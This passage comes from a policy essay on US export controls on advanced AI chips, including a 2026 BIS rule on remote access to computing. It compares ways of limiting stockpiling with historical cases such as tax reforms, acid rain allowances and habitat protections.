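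Taking comments after the rule is in force prevents a rush during the comment period, but companies have to comply with the first draft. Morrison Foerster expects them to focus on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites. After comments close, BIS will have 29 days to fix any mistakes before the deadline for existing centres. The rule could also still change, so buyers have to guess at its final terms.

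In practice, the notice was also longer than three days. After the House passed its remote-access bill in January, Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) advised cloud providers and their customers to start preparing. The Information then reported that the rule was nearly finished, and some Chinese companies tried to reserve capacity before it appeared. BIS can keep its drafting secret more easily than Congress can, but apparently not completely secret.

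### Why a limit on use reaches chips already bought

Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on certain uses can affect a chip that the buyer already has, as long as the government has some power over the person running it.

BIS did this by attaching the control to the hardware, without declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS's old position on that question survives in a narrower form. US export law counts a change in how someone uses a controlled item abroad as a kind of transfer, which can require a licence. If a Malaysian centre bought chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI lab above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster says this applies even if the centre's current owner had no part in the original purchase.

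The firm also points out that operators cannot use the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small American component. The chips therefore remain controlled even when built into a foreign-made server.

BIS's May 2026 guidance on chips for Chinese-headquartered companies differed in covering only sales. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that legitimate data-centre operators could go on using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice". NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips had gone out in the year before the guidance. Companies that bought during that year kept what they had gained for about six months, until the November rule also required a licence for large-scale use.

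The possibility of such a rule should discourage stockpiling. In the earlier example of a single chip purchase, a buyer who expects a ban to make chips scarce should buy early if the chance of a ban is above one third. Now suppose some bans also limit use, forcing the owner to sell the chip, bought for 100, to a permitted user for 60. If a quarter of bans include this limit, the threshold rises to one half, and if half include it, buying early never pays.

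This works only for chips that the government can reach. An American rule on use would have little effect on a Chinese company that holds H800s in its own building in Shanghai. The November rule also leaves out high-bandwidth memory, one of the best goods to stockpile. And a lab could rent just under 12 million TPP at each of several centres, but centres networked to work as one count together. Training a large model requires chips that exchange data constantly, so capacity split across unconnected centres is much less useful for training.

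Use controls are harder to defend than sales controls. An operator who bought chips legally to serve Chinese customers now needs permission to keep serving them, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments as "contestable". Data-centre companies in countries that have no dispute with the United States may conclude that the conditions on an American chip can change after they buy it, which would give them a reason to look at other suppliers.

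### Reactions so far

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale" to China, although Nvidia could still sell the H200 there under licence at the time. The Chinese government called the controls "economic coercion", according to an Associated Press report that EconoTimes cites.

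Companies in the five newly restricted countries have their own grounds for complaint, because a Singaporean or Brazilian company now needs a licence for advanced chips while an American-owned rival in the same city needs none if the exporter reports the sale. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, presents this as an advantage for American cloud companies and dates the first monthly reporting cycle to 1 December. The exemption reduces the risk of arbitrary refusal for companies that American officials can easily supervise, but it does not lift the separate limit on serving Chinese customers.

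The day after the rule took effect, President Trump told reporters that the government was not allowing data centres to go into other countries and promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that build them there. He gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. Anyone planning a data centre abroad now faces a threat with no start date or written terms, which undoes some of the benefit of a rule that gave buyers almost no time to rush purchases.

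There seems to be no public data yet on how many centres have applied for licences or whether Chinese companies have moved their work elsewhere.

### Backdated cut-offs

A government can announce a rule in advance without starting a rush to buy if it applies the rule to everything bought since the announcement, or since some earlier date.

The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 raised the top tax rate on capital gains from 20% to 28% but kept the old rate until the end of the year. Americans hurried to sell shares and property. Treasury figures put their realised gains at about $172 billion in 1985, $328 billion in 1986 and $148 billion in 1987. Applying the new rate to sales from the day the bill appeared would have prevented most of that surge.

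In March 2002, Congress let companies immediately deduct 30% of the cost of certain equipment, including equipment bought since 11 September 2001. Because the law covered these earlier purchases, a company that had expected the tax break had no reason to put off buying while Congress debated it.

Backdating a rule upsets few people when it grants a benefit, but can be plainly unfair when it imposes a burden. In 1986 Congress accidentally created a generous estate-tax deduction, and the executor of one estate, Jerry Carlton, took a loss of $631,000 on a share sale to qualify for it. About 14 months later, Congress withdrew the deduction retroactively to its start. The Supreme Court upheld the retroactive withdrawal in *United States v. Carlton* (1994), partly because the period was modest and Congress was correcting a mistake.

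Export controls have less room to apply retroactively. The US Constitution forbids the government to punish someone for an act that was legal at the time, so BIS can't criminalize a past shipment that was legal when it was made. It can refuse to protect orders placed after the announcement, as it did in the 2020 rule on Huawei. This lets factories finish work already under way without exempting new orders that buyers rush to place. Buyers who act on rumours can still place their orders before the cut-off.

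### Caps that count earlier purchases

A cap on a buyer's total holdings makes early purchases count against later ones. If the limit is 120 chips and a buyer rushes to get 90, it may buy only 30 more. A buyer that doubts the government will keep its word may still prefer 90 chips now to a promise of 120.

In 1990 the US Congress created the Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from power stations and gave their owners allowances, each good for one ton. The first limits took effect in 1995, so the industry had about five years' notice. But the number of allowances depended mainly on how much fuel each plant had burned in 1985–87, so no plant could get a bigger share by burning more coal in 1991.

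Owners could also save unused allowances for later, and they cut pollution early. In 1995 the plants in the programme emitted about 5.3 million tons while holding allowances for 8.7 million. By the end of 1999 they had saved about 11.6 million allowances, which they began to use when tighter limits took effect in 2000. Some of the early cuts would have happened anyway, because cheaper rail freight had made low-sulphur coal from the western United States more attractive.

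The success of acid rain allowances transfers only partly to chips. A chip bought early keeps working, whereas coal burned in 1994 was no use to a power station in 1996. Saved allowances were also fairly harmless because acid rain depends largely on total pollution over many years. A government that wants to keep a rival from training a very large model cares about how much compute that rival can use at one time, so it should not let buyers save unused quota.

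BIS has tried several caps on chip exports. The Diffusion Rule counted exports from two weeks before its publication, too short a period to catch much early buying. A separate exception let any one buyer receive 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 1,700 H200s, per calendar year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Because the allowance reset each year, a buyer could have used one in December and another in January. For the H200, BIS limited shipments to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to American customers. This keeps a Chinese rush from growing without limit, but it doesn't count a buyer's earlier purchases toward the cap.

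Baselines go out of date, so a company that has grown since the baseline year gets too little and one that has shrunk gets more than it needs. A regulator also has to know what everyone holds, which is difficult when smugglers supply part of the market. National caps also cause diplomatic friction. Many of the countries that objected to the Diffusion Rule were friendly to the United States and disliked having a quota at all.

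### Phase-ins

When a rule tightens in steps, each step can become a deadline that people stockpile to beat. Phased-in tax cuts can have the reverse effect, giving people a reason to wait. In 2001 Congress scheduled a gradual reduction in income tax rates, with the top rate due to fall from 39.6% to 35% by 2006. In *Phased-In Tax Cuts and Economic Activity* (2006), Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro argued that people had reason to put off work and production until rates were lower. Their model suggests that this slowed the recovery from the 2001 recession, and that activity picked up after Congress made the remaining cuts immediate in 2003. The result depends on how willing people are to shift their work between years, and economists disagree about that.

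Equipment purchases are easier to reschedule. House and Shapiro's *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* (2008) studied the temporary equipment deduction that Congress introduced in 2002, raised to 50% in 2003 and let expire at the end of 2004. They estimated that a subsidy worth 1% of the price raised investment in the affected equipment by 6% to 14%. The response was strongest for long-lived equipment, because buying a machine a year early matters little to someone who will own it for twenty years. By that reasoning, a phased control on chipmaking tools should cause a bigger rush than one on accelerators, which have shorter lives.

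A phase-in works better if it limits quantities from the first day. The table applies several designs to the earlier example, in which buyers normally take 10 chips a month.

| Design | Chips bought before the full ban | Chips blocked over 27 months |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | 0 | 270 |
| Three months' notice, no limit | 90 | 180 |
| Three months' notice, purchases held at the usual rate | 30 | 240 |
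| Three months to deliver 15 chips already on order | 15 | 255 |
| Limit falls to 8, 6, 4 and 2 a month, then zero | 20 | 250 |

Capping purchases at the usual rate during the notice period prevents the stockpiling of all 60 chips and still leaves three months for comment and talks with allies. The cap requires a licence or a count for every sale, so BIS would have to impose this smaller control without notice before announcing the larger one. Someone must also decide who gets the limited supply. Existing customers will want shares that match their past orders, which would leave newcomers with nothing.

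### Published triggers

A rule can name the event that will tighten it, so buyers don't have to guess what officials will do. But people then adjust their behavior to that event.

Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner may face limits on logging if a protected bird moves in. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and protecting one colony's habitat could cost a landowner as much as $200,000 in lost timber. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael used 1984–1990 data on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina and found that owners near known colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. Daowei Zhang's survey-based study (2004) found that landowners in the Carolinas were 25% more likely to cut if they knew or believed that woodpeckers lived within a mile.

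Mapping land as protected habitat can prompt its owners to develop it early, just as the presence of a protected bird can. John List, Michael Margolis and Daniel Osgood (2006) studied land around Tucson, Arizona, after officials moved to protect the habitat of a small owl. Owners of the affected land developed it about a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

From 1995, officials offered landowners in North Carolina "safe harbor" agreements, which guaranteed that those who improved woodpecker habitat would face no additional restrictions if more birds arrived. A chip regulator could similarly promise approved buyers a steady supply for several years if they agreed not to stockpile. The hard part would be ensuring that the promise still held after a change of president.

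The November rule is vague about what would lead to more countries being listed. The Commerce Secretary may add to the five, and BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. A data-centre company in a neighbouring country can see that its country might be next but doesn't know what would put it on the list, so it has reason to order early. Publishing the criteria would let the company find out, but it would also let smugglers learn how much evasion the United States is prepared to ignore. Publicly singling out more countries would also strain relations with their governments.

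Triggers can also turn out to measure the wrong thing. In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it would keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5% and inflation stayed under control. By early 2014 unemployment had fallen to 6.7%, partly because people had stopped looking for work, and in March the Fed dropped the 6.5% threshold. Measures of AI capability are newer and less settled than the unemployment rate.

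### Expiry dates and escape clauses

If a ban has an expiry date, buyers know how long they have to wait, so they have less reason to build a large reserve or switch to a domestic supplier. An expiry date on a permission gives them more reason to stock up before it ends. Temporary subsidies can also bring purchases forward. In the summer of 2009, the US "Cash for Clunkers" programme paid people to trade in old cars for new ones. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi (2012) found that it produced about 370,000 extra sales in two months, but that lower sales afterwards had offset nearly all of them by March 2010.

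Temporary rules also need renewing, and companies have to guess what will happen at each renewal date, as they did with the yearly vote on Chinese tariffs in the 1990s and do now with the end of the Affiliates Rule's suspension. Expiry is also awkward for allies, because a government that has passed its own law to match an American control doesn't want the American one to lapse.

Escape clauses let a government suspend a rule in an emergency, and in theory they work best when using them carries a penalty. World trade rules have such a clause for surges in imports. In March 2002 the United States used it to put tariffs of up to 30% on steel, planned to last three years. The World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs, the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American goods, and the president withdrew them in December 2003, more than a year early. The pressure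 worked, but only after importers had paid the tariffs for 21 months.

Licences allow exceptions to American chip controls, and officials face few drawbacks when they grant one. With the H20, the government was even due to collect 15% of the proceeds, so it stood to make money from the exception. Officials would have more reason to avoid casual exceptions if, for example, they had to explain each large licence to Congress in public or wait 60 days before it took effect. Such a delay would suit a loosening of the controls, because buyers who know that sales will soon be legal have reason to wait, but a 60-day delay before a tightening would give them time to stock up.
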